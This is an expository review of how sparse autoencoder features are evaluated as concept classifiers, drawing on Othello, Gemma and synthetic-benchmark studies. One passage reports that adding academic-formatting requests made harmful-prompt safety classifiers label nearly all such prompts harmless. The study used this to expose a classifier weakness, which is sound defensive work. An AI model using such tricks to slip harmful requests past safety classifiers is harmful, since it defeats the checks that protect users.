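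Some of the 113 tasks are similar, so their results are not independent evidence. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sorts the tasks into 60 families of related concepts and gives each family equal weight. It compares two SAEs with nearly equal sparsity and reconstruction error, and finds no advantage for its new training method at $k$ = 1, 2 or 5. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses both the SAEBench tasks and the larger collection, with $k$ up to 32.

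### How good is the best single feature?

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly studied classifiers with many features, but they also looked for the best single feature for each dataset. They used Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family, and an SAE with 131,000 features. From the 128 features with the largest differences between positive and negative texts, they took the one that did best alone. Some of their results are set out here next to logistic regression on the model's own activations, both measured by AUROC on the last token:

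| Concept | Best single feature | Logistic regression | Description of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | Living rooms and parlours |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | Conspiracy theories, secretive organisations |
| The athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | 0.995 | Basketball teams and players |
| Spam | 0.907 | 0.999 | Text messaging |
| ChatGPT wrote the text | 0.816 | 0.975 | Statistical or numerical data |
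| The question is about beliefs | 0.638 | 0.985 | Status or condition in technical contexts |

With Huben's cut-off of 0.9, the probe passes on all six concepts and the SAE has a good classifier for four. The fake-news feature shows that a feature can pass without meaning the same thing as the concept. It responds to conspiracy theories, which are a good clue to fake news in this dataset, but a true report about a conspiracy theory would presumably activate it too.

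The researchers selected these examples because they found them interesting, so four out of six is not an estimate for all 113 datasets. Their full selection has 19 tasks, and the best feature exceeds 0.9 on 12 of them, including the three news topics where the label could be predicted from text length. Still, the contrast with Othello is large. Single features do well on several of these concepts, while no feature in Huben's first SAE qualified as a good classifier of who owns a disc.

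The "living room" result also depends on whether the concept is the English phrase or the room itself. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.64. A dataset in one language can't show that the feature is an excellent classifier for the English words but a poor one for the room.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests single features in the opposite direction, starting from existing descriptions of 500 SAE features in Gemma-2 models and treating each description as a concept. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the researchers scored the original feature by its highest activation in each text. The average AUROC was only about 0.70. A much simpler method reached about 0.94. It takes the average activation vector of the texts with the concept, subtracts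 that of the texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

Much of the gap comes from the descriptions. When Wu, Arora and colleagues ignored them and picked the feature with the best AUROC on labelled training texts, the average rose to about 0.92. Features are also picked this way when counting good classifiers, so the 0.70 is a poor guide to that measure. The 0.70 matters more to someone who looks up a feature by its description and relies on it to detect the concept described.

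### Many features against ordinary classifiers

In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features help in building classifiers. They reasoned that if features correspond to concepts, a classifier built from them should need fewer examples and be more robust to misleading data, so they concentrated on conditions that are difficult for ordinary methods.

The researchers' SAE classifiers used logistic regression on 16 or 128 features, chosen by the difference in average activation on the last token. They compared these with logistic regression on the activations themselves and four other standard methods, including small neural networks and decision trees. For every dataset, they chose a method on validation data and scored it on test data, once choosing from only the ordinary methods and once with the SAE classifiers added. The difference between the two test scores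 is what a practitioner would gain from having an SAE.

This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. When the training labels were noisy or the test texts were of a different kind, the researchers instead compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | SAE chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
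| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE worse on average |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation or altered names | SAE often worse |

Adding methods to choose from can lead to a worse choice, because one may look good on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they compared the best SAE classifier directly with the best ordinary one, and the SAE classifier still did worse. The results for all conditions except shifted data held up on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with SAEs from a different group.

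They then investigated why the SAE classifiers did poorly on shifted data. The classifiers might have relied on irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the concept in the training texts. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This improved results on two of three tasks, but by much less than the shift had lowered them. Even the relevant features often failed on the new texts, as the "living room" feature did in French.

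These results are compatible with a high count of good classifiers. The best feature for "living room" passes any reasonable cut-off, but logistic regression is perfect on that task, so the SAE cannot improve on it. The experiment is strong evidence against using these SAEs to build classifiers when labelled data are available, but much weaker evidence about whether people can find concepts in them.

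### Why some studies favour SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested SAE classifiers on three Gemma 2 models, using tasks such as detecting toxic messages and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The classifiers reached an average F1 above 0.8 across classes and often beat two baselines, a linear classifier on the model's activations at the last token and TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones.

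The classifier's inputs differ from those Kantamneni and colleagues used. Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's activations over all the tokens, set sums above 1 to 1 and all others to 0, and gave the classifier all the features, at least 16,000. The SAE classifier therefore had information from the whole text, while the baseline trained on activations used only the last token. TF-IDF also used the whole text, so the comparison with it shows that SAE features contain more than word counts. But the comparison with activations can't show whether SAE features are better than the activations they came from.

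Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much the pooling matters on 60 of their datasets. With only the last token, the SAE classifiers beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When they gave the SAE classifiers the maximum over all tokens and left the baseline with the last one, that rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline access to all the tokens as well, with a classifier of the form

$$\sum_{t} a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s} e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

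where $x_t$ is the activation vector for token $t$. The classifier learns two directions from the labels. The direction $v$ detects the concept, and $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ each token gets. With this option added, and with both sides free to choose between the last token and pooling, SAE classifiers won on 8.7% of datasets. So more than half of the apparent improvement came from an unfair baseline, though a little of it survived.

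The two studies also differ on whether to replace activations with zeros and ones. Gallifant and colleagues recommend it, but it made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it with the same threshold of 1. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the threshold to each feature's maximum activation instead of the sum, which may matter. With sums, a feature that has an activation of 0.1 on each of eleven tokens counts as "on", and more features are on in long texts than in short ones.

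An earlier Anthropic note, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, falls between the two. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons and described the results as preliminary. With maximum pooling, SAE features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better than features from the largest SAE. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of letters and digits, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

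This result is the reverse of what Kantamneni and colleagues found for shifted data, but it comes from a single topic, and the researchers had trained their SAE on extra biology text. Their baseline also took the maximum of each activation vector entry over all tokens, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. Individual entries have no particular meaning, so their separate maxima may not describe anything the model represents.

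The Anthropic researchers made better use of people's ability to read the features. They noticed that their classifier treated requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit and italics, as a sign of harmlessness, because the harmless training prompts contained more of them. They then added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each. The classifier based on features now labeled nearly all 900 as harmless, and so did the one based on raw activations, so a feature had revealed a weakness in a classifier that did not use features. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the full-stop shortcut in the ChatGPT data in the same way, though they could also find it by running the ordinary classifier on a large sample of text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

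In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on similar new requests, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar kinds. A probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations also did worse on unfamiliar kinds, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. A count of good classifiers would treat harmful intent as one more concept that a probe can find and no single feature matches, regardless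 of how well the 20 features did together.

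## Classifier scores, reconstruction error and recovery of known features

Designers of SAEs usually judge a new design by how well it reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. In 2024, Andrew Quaisley judged designs by their number of good classifiers instead. He trained SAEs on Huben's OthelloGPT and varied how they keep features inactive. His experiment was an early test of whether SAEs with lower reconstruction error also have more good classifiers.

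### Ways to enforce sparsity

All of Quaisley's SAEs had separate encoder and decoder weights, worked on the activations after layer 3 and trained for four passes over 100,000 games. Only the sparsity method changed. Quaisley compared the standard penalty, known as L1, with three other penalties, with rules that change the activations directly, and with no sparsity method at all. The best SAE he found for each method had these results:

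| Method | How it limits activity | Good classifiers | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity | No limit | 1 | – |
| L1 | Penalty on the sum of activations | 29 | – |
| Smoothed L0 | Penalty close to the number of active features | 38 | 7.9% |
| Freshman's dream | Penalty on how evenly activity is spread | 21 | 7.7% |
| Without-top-k | Penalty on everything outside the *k* largest activations | 28 | 12.3% |
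| Top-k | Keeps the *k* largest activations, sets the rest to zero | 34 | 13.2% |
| Leaky top-k | Keeps the *k* largest, shrinks the rest to at most 0.5 | 45 | 13.2% |
| Dimension reduction | Like leaky top-k, but picks a new *k* for each input | 43 | 18.5% |

The "freshman's dream" is the mistaken belief that $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2$. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty named after it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

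If three features have an activation of 2 and the rest are at 0, the penalty is 36/12, or 3. When all the active features are equally strong, the penalty equals how many there are, and doubling every activation doesn't change it.

The SAE with no sparsity method had only one good classifier. Its training rewarded only reconstruction, so it presumably had the lowest reconstruction error, and low error alone evidently doesn't produce good classifiers.

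Among the other SAEs, reconstruction error is a poor guide to the number of good classifiers. Smoothed L0 and freshman's dream left almost the same share of the variance unexplained but had 38 and 21 good classifiers, respectively. Top-k and leaky top-k had equal errors but counts of 34 and 45. The dimension reduction SAE had the largest error and the second-highest count. Across the six SAEs with both figures, the rank correlation between error and count is about +0.7. Worse reconstruction tended to go with more good classifiers in this sample, but six SAEs are far too few to establish a relationship.

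Part of leaky top-k's lead may come from how AUROC works. If a feature just misses the *k* largest on a positive example, ordinary top-k sets its activation to zero, so the example ties with every negative on which the feature is also zero. Leaky top-k keeps a small activation, which is enough to rank the example above those negatives. A feature could therefore pass an AUROC of 0.9 because of activations that ordinary top-k deletes, even if its direction is no better. Scoring the leaky SAE again with the small activations set to zero would test this. The leak also seemed to help training. In the best ordinary top-k SAE, 15.1% of the features were dead (they never fired), while none of the leaky SAEs had any dead features.

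Quaisley chose settings by educated guess and trained batches of roughly 8 to 16 SAEs. Counting good classifiers took a lot of computation, so he first discarded the SAEs that looked weak on sparsity and unexplained variance, and counted only for the rest. He then used the results to choose settings for another batch. He regarded this as a search for methods that deserve further study, and did not think it showed that anyone should replace L1.

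The table shows the best SAE for each method, which favours methods with more attempts. Quaisley used Huben's L1 penalty strength and got 29, compared with Huben's 33, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A gap like the one between 34 and 38 therefore means little, but noise is a less likely explanation for the gap between 29 and 45. Quaisley also screened out SAEs with poor reconstruction before counting, so the experiment can't show what happens to the count when reconstruction is very poor.

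### Coverage and loss recovered

The board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues covers many more SAEs, over 500 for each game. They plotted each SAE's loss recovered against its L0. The best SAEs form a curve that rises steeply at first, as extra active features greatly improve reconstruction, and then flattens. Coverage (the average best F1) and board reconstruction were both highest around the bend in this curve. When the researchers inspected features by hand, SAEs from that region also made the most sense to them.

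The measures broadly agree about which SAEs are bad. Very sparse SAEs lose too much information. SAEs with very many active features, such as Quaisley's SAE without a sparsity method, reconstruct well but classify poorly.

The measures agree less about SAEs near the bend. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues see this as support for their measures because a larger SAE has more capacity and should be better, but this assumes part of what they want to show. A larger SAE also has more chances to match each concept, as Klotz and colleagues showed in tests on untrained SAEs. Board reconstruction is better evidence because its score comes from new games.

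The measures also disagreed about a training method that the study introduced, *p-annealing*. It replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. When $p = 1$, an activation of 32 costs 32 times as much as an activation of 1. When $p = 0.2$, it costs only twice as much, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features and does less to shrink the strong ones.

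Karvonen and colleagues compared standard SAEs trained with p-annealing to Gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is and need 50% more computation to run. On chess, Gated SAEs had a higher loss recovered but about the same coverage, so the extra computation seems worthwhile only when judged by loss recovered. We can't tell from the game experiments which measure is the better guide, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a chess model.

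### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data with 16,384 known true features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, adjusted to overlap less with the others. A typical direction still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features would be equally crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

To make an activation vector, a program first draws which true features are active. A few features are very common and most are rare, with rates from 0.05% to 40% of inputs. About two thirds belong to 128 trees, in which a "child" can be active only if its "parent" is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal" that are never active together. The features also have weak random correlations. The program then gives each active feature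 a strength and adds up the features' directions, scaled by these strengths. On average, 34 true features are active at once.

The SAEs in the benchmark have only 4,096 features, because an SAE for a language model is probably also too small for everything the model represents. Two scores measure how well they do:

- For *F1*, each SAE feature is paired with the true feature whose direction is most similar. Its F1 is then its score as a classifier for whether that true feature is active, and the benchmark averages this over all SAE features.
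- The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) leaves the activations out. It matches SAE directions one-to-one with true directions and averages the absolute cosine between them.

The researchers trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. The best F1, about 0.88, came from a Matryoshka SAE. This design trains the first 128 features to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the rest, and does the same for the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages the SAE to keep common, general features intact, but limits how well the full set can reconstruct the activations. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best MCC, despite explaining relatively little of the variance.

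Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. They have no separate encoder. They pick the feature whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on the remainder a fixed number of times. This is a sensible way to reduce the error, but a feature can be picked because it happens to point towards the remainder, even if the true feature it corresponds to is absent.

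A further experiment supports that explanation. The researchers varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions make the true directions overlap more. With more overlap, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected on a harder problem. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, because they used accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the data, but their F1 and MCC fell.

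This is stronger evidence than the Othello table that reconstruction can be misleading, because here the right answer is known. Reconstruction may still matter, though. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, usually considered the two best all-round designs, were close to each other on all three measures. The overall pattern also held under changes to the correlations, the activation rates and the depth of the family trees.

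The benchmark's data satisfy the assumption that concepts are directions, but everything else about them was chosen partly by guesswork. Other artificial data give a different ranking. In one version of the test by Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly, while Matryoshka, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance and recovered almost none. *SynthSAEBench* gives an approximation in which the overlap between closest neighbours grows as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions. By this approximation, the overlap is about two and a half times as large in Korznikov's 100-dimensional data as in the benchmark's, which may explain part of the difference in ranking. In both cases, though, explained variance failed to identify the SAE that had found the true features.

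### Precision, recall and the linear probes

Every design showed the same trade-off between precision and recall. As L0 rises, SAE features fire more often, both when their true feature is active and when it isn't. Choosing an L0 is therefore a little like choosing a single firing threshold for the whole SAE.

No SAE in the original study came near an F1 of 1 at any L0. To test whether an F1 near 1 was possible on this data, the researchers used labels to train linear probes for the 4,096 most common true features. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.9999 but an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

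The gap between 0.9999 and 0.974 is again due to low base rates. Counting classifiers with an AUROC above 0.9 would show little of the difference between classifiers in this range, but F1 can still distinguish them.

### Good classifiers with imperfect directions

In March 2026, one of this benchmark's designers had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 work on improving the F1, mostly unsupervised, as described in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. Claude repeatedly picked an idea, tested it and wrote a report. It raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions, it reached 0.97, about the same as the probes' score.

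One of the changes in Claude's SAE came from a 2010 paper on an older method of finding sparse descriptions. The SAE makes an initial estimate of the activations, computes the remaining reconstruction error, and uses it to correct the estimate. A small correction helped, but more than three rounds increased explained variance while making the features track the true ones less well, a problem Matching Pursuit also has.

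Bart Bussmann, the lead author of the Matryoshka paper, reported a higher F1 of 0.989 from a similar project. His agents' method works on an SAE that has already been trained. For each active feature, it checks whether removing it would make the reconstruction worse, and switches it off if not. So reconstruction can help decide whether an individual feature should fire, even though the total error is a poor measure of the SAE.

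This method also beats the linear probes. A probe computes one weighted sum of the activations, while the method takes the other active features into account, so a linear probe doesn't set an upper limit on the performance of every kind of SAE.

Some of these gains may be specific to the benchmark. The designer suspects that Claude tuned its SAE too closely to this one set of artificial data. On language models, the correction step at its original strength broke the SAE, and a weaker correction gave results too noisy to judge.

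The directions improved less than the classifiers. When Claude's SAE had an F1 of 0.97, its MCC was 0.84, up from 0.78. Most of the remaining shortfall is due to the decoder's size. A decoder with 4,096 directions reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when the designer gave it the true activations. The data contain 16,384 true features, and a small decoder can reduce its error by tilting its directions towards the features it has no directions left to represent. A feature can therefore fire at almost exactly the right times while its direction is a mixture of true features.

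The reverse also happens, as it did with some of Huben's features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used artificial data to check SAE features whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.90 with a true feature. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of these features never fired when the true feature was present, compared with up to 77% in a deliberately degraded one. Some of the features that never fired had a cosine of almost exactly 1.

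### The wrong number of active features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a right value and that an SAE with too few active features learns the wrong features *because* it is trained to reconstruct well. Many other papers treat L0 as a free choice and show how reconstruction varies with it.

An SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by learning a mixture of true features instead of a single true one. Suppose two perpendicular true features, A and B, have strength 1 whenever they are present, and A is present in 80% of the cases where B is. If an SAE can use only one feature to reconstruct those cases and uses the true direction of B, it misses A in 80% of them, and its average squared error is 0.8. If it uses B plus 0.8 of A instead, the average error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which is four fifths lower.

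Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in artificial data with five true features, two of them active on average. One of the five tends to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started an SAE from the correct directions but limited it to an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from those directions, adding some of the co-occurring feature to each of the other four. When they made the correlation negative, training subtracted some of that feature instead.

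On data with 50 true features and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore mean rejecting a perfect set of features. Too high an L0 also mixed features, but less badly. Many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, while all of them were affected at 5.

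Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If each direction represents one concept, a typical input should extend very little along most directions, since most concepts are absent from most inputs. If a direction mixes several concepts, many inputs extend somewhat along it. The researchers measured how far inputs extend along every SAE direction, ranked the values, and took one from around the middle. In the artificial data with 50 features, this value was lowest at the true L0.

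They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The indicator of mixing rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing results were best near the same L0. Most public SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100, so if these findings are right, many published tests use SAEs that are too sparse.

The evidence for a particular L0 comes from a few layers of two small models and is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The best L0 for single features may also differ a little from the best one for sixteen features, since each fitted a different sign of mixing better. There may be no single right value, because some features in Gemma looked cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others looked worse.

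Othello allows a rough check, because Huben estimates that the board alone requires 64 active features. Quaisley's best top-k SAE used *k* = 85 and his best leaky top-k SAE used *k* = 70, both a little above 64. His search was too small to show that these values are the best, but they are close to what one would expect.

### Testing the tests

Sparse probing seems to measure something real, since it peaks near the L0 that looks right. Chanin examined how reliable it is in a May 2026 audit of SAEBench. The audit repeated each test on the same SAE, compared scores with the truth on artificial data, and checked whether the tests can distinguish different SAEs.

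For the repeats, Chanin ran every test five times with new random seeds on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 features. The SAE stayed the same, so all the variation came from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before one can say with 95% confidence that their scores really differ. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.776 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. These are the results for accuracy with a single feature:

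| Version of sparse probing | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Larger, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

With one run per SAE, a difference of two or three percentage points on the original test is therefore within the noise. Even a reliable difference may depend on the choice of tasks. Over five runs of each SAE on the original test, a smaller one from the same collection, with 16,000 features, averaged 0.756, clearly better than the larger one's 0.722, but on the 113 datasets both averaged 0.763.

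Chanin also tested two deliberately broken SAEs. One had its decoder directions shuffled, so that every feature contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Its sparse probing accuracy with five features was 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, as does a count of good classifiers, so neither can detect a broken decoder. The other SAE had random weights but a similar L0, and reached 0.744, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

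### Do higher scores go with the right features?

For the comparison with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, which he had helped to design. They covered five designs at seven levels of L0. He ran an artificial version of sparse probing on them, with tasks such as "is true feature 1,347 active?", and calculated the rank correlation between the test score and the two measures of recovery. With one SAE feature per task, the results were:

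| Task | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 4,096 most common true features | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| A combination of two or three of them | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| A rarer true feature, which the SAE is probably too small to have | +0.01 | −0.35 |

The correlation of +0.70 is fairly good, meaning that SAEs with higher scores on single features usually had directions closer to the true ones. On average, SAEs also gained no credit for features they shouldn't have. But that safeguard can fail. With 16 SAE features per task, the correlation for the rare features rose to around +0.7 in two variants of the data, one with more frequent features and one with more variable strengths.

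Sparse probing tests classification, yet it agrees better with directions than with F1. Its classifier sets its own threshold, so a feature that fires too often, but more strongly on true cases, still scores well. The tasks also have equal numbers of positives and negatives, so false alarms on rare features lower the score less. F1 on the full data penalises both excess firing and false alarms. In most of the five designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, while MCC stayed level or improved. The +0.70 correlation may therefore partly reflect differences in L0, and could be weaker between designs at the same L0.

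When nearly all SAEs score close to the maximum, the test can still identify a bad one but can't help choose among good ones. With 16 features per task, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on the single true features, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Still, sparse probing did much better than some alternatives. Spurious Correlation Removal, another SAEBench test, measures whether deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier. At the test's usual setting, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

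### Similar SAEs

The last part of the audit is closest to what designers do. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100 on Gemma-2-2B and tested them repeatedly during training. Both versions of sparse probing distinguished these four SAEs, and the larger version was more consistent.

He then made the task harder by using four variants of the Matryoshka design that differ only in how many nested groups each training step uses. He trained each variant from three random seeds. If a test can detect the difference between variants, its scores should vary more between variants than between seeds or points in training.

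With one feature per task, the variant accounted for only 5% of the variation in scores on the original sparse probing test, while the training seed accounted for 71%. A different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. On the larger version of the test, the variant accounted for 27%, more than chance would produce, but most of the variation was still noise. Only seven of 34 scores passed Chanin's threshold of 20%, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error.

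Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure in one respect, as it ranked the four variants in the same order for every seed. But it ranked the variant with one group first, while the variant with two groups scored best on the larger sparse probing test with five features, also for every seed. Repeatability doesn't make reconstruction error the better measure, since the Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance in *SynthSAEBench* just as reliably.

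Chanin's test makes Quaisley's ranking of methods less certain. Quaisley's methods differ from one another more than Chanin's four variants do, so some of the differences in his table are probably real. But he used one model and one list of concepts, and reported one SAE per method. In Chanin's test, changing only the seed was enough to change which variant won.

### A design that improves single features

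The newest work gives some reason to think that better features and better classifiers can occur together. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin, October 2026) introduced BeFOND, an SAE without an encoder.

BeFOND estimates how likely each feature is to be present and lets the features compete over several steps. Vafaii and colleagues explain this with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof points to rain, which explains the wet grass and makes the sprinkler less likely. A standard SAE feature can't fully reproduce this reasoning because it computes a single weighted sum. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if two true features have partly overlapping directions, no function of a single weighted sum can give, for every input, the exact probability that one of them is present. The same limit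 applies to a linear probe, which helps explain how Bussmann's refinement could beat the probes.

The second change lets BeFOND learn rare and common features at more similar speeds. In ordinary training, a feature that is seldom active gets few updates to its direction, so BeFOND scales the updates to compensate.

On artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, BeFOND recovered the true directions more accurately than the SAEs it was compared with, and its advantage grew as the directions overlapped more. On Gemma-2-2B, it was also better at detecting concepts with single features. Its results kept improving as Vafaii and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,000 to 524,000, while those of the other designs mostly levelled off. Adding features gave all the designs more chances to match a concept, so those extra chances can't explain the difference.

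BeFOND, like Matching Pursuit, computes its activations over several steps, so that alone can't explain the poor features of Matching Pursuit SAEs. The evidence on Gemma is also better than most, because Vafaii and colleagues used the larger sparse probing test and a test of whether features can change one attribute of a thing without affecting others. Apart from the basic measures, only these two kinds of test could distinguish similar SAEs in Chanin's audit.

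## Why a useful autoencoder can get a low count

The feature Huben found for a row of white discs was most active when white held the five squares from F2 to F6, and only partly active when the white line ran from E2 to E6 instead. The feature is easy to describe, but it added nothing to the count because each of Huben's 192 concepts concerns a single square, and F4 is often white when the rest of the line is not.

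Adding straight lines of five discs would have doubled Huben's original list of 192 concepts, because such a line fits on the board in 96 ways, counting diagonals, and can belong to either player. Lines of other lengths would have added more. Huben could only test features one guess at a time and left the vast majority unexamined, so nobody knows how many others had a meaning of this kind.

### Whose concepts?

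Bloom objected that the model might work with other concepts, which he summed up as "you don't get to pick the ontology". Apart from features for legal moves, he saw no clear reason to expect SAE features to classify the board the way probes do.

Huben agreed and said this was part of what made the result interesting. A model might have both concepts that people understand and concepts alien to them, and an SAE might miss the ones people understand. Huben asked what would follow if this happened in an artificial general intelligence that people were trying to interpret.

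Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A low count means that the SAE lacks features for the concepts on the list, which is a defect for anyone who needs those concepts, but the SAE may still describe the model well. Bloom's objection is weaker for Othello than it would be for ordinary text, because Nanda and colleagues' edits had already shown that the model uses the directions for single squares.

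Testers who work with text rarely have such evidence, and even a simple concept can fail to describe what a feature responds to. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared features from 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with concepts such as "this token begins with b". For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fires on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the features were especially likely to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. The SAEs had learned something like "b near the start", which was not one of the concepts tested.

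The same thing happens with images. Klotz and colleagues used "orange upperparts" as one of their bird concepts. Three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matching features showed birds with orange plumage on the underside. The features seem to represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird, and they lose precision because the label is more specific.

### Features for combinations

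Bloom also argued that the sparsity penalty favours features for combinations of concepts over features for the concepts themselves. This argument applies even if the list matches the model's concepts perfectly.

Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct a model's activations for 100 coloured shapes. Twenty are blue squares, 20 are blue but not square, 20 are square but not blue, and 40 are neither. The model represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with one feature for "blue" and one for "square" reconstructs both properties perfectly. An SAE with three features, for "blue and square", "blue and not square" and "square and not blue", also reconstructs them perfectly. The direction for "blue and square" lies halfway between the other two. This direction has length 1, so the feature must have an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to reconstruct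 both properties.

| Total activation | Blue square | Blue, not square | Square, not blue | All 100 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features for "blue" and "square" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Features for the three combinations | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 68 |

The combinations give an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty, so training favours them if the SAE has a feature to spare. They also help an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations, because a blue square then takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two. A standard encoder can compute all three features. For "blue and not square", it subtracts the "square" direction from the "blue" one, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero.

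The best feature for "blue" now fires on only 20 of the 40 blue shapes. Its precision is still 1, but its recall has dropped to 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.75. The same is true for "square". The SAE had two perfect classifiers and now has none that pass a cut-off of 0.9, although its training loss has improved and the model hasn't changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a larger version of this example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, two of which are active for each input. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If all combinations are equally common, the larger SAE's best feature for "blue" has a recall of one third.

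Comments from two of Huben's readers suggest that real SAEs do this. One reported that features in the later layers of the original OthelloGPT often represented a combination of a few neighbouring squares. The other suggested that long runs of one colour may be so common in Othello games that one feature for the whole run gives a lower training loss than separate features for its squares. In that case, using different games might raise the count, while a different training method might not raise it much.

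Bloom also predicted from the argument that features should classify the squares well when used together. Karvonen and colleagues' high scores for board reconstruction fit this prediction.

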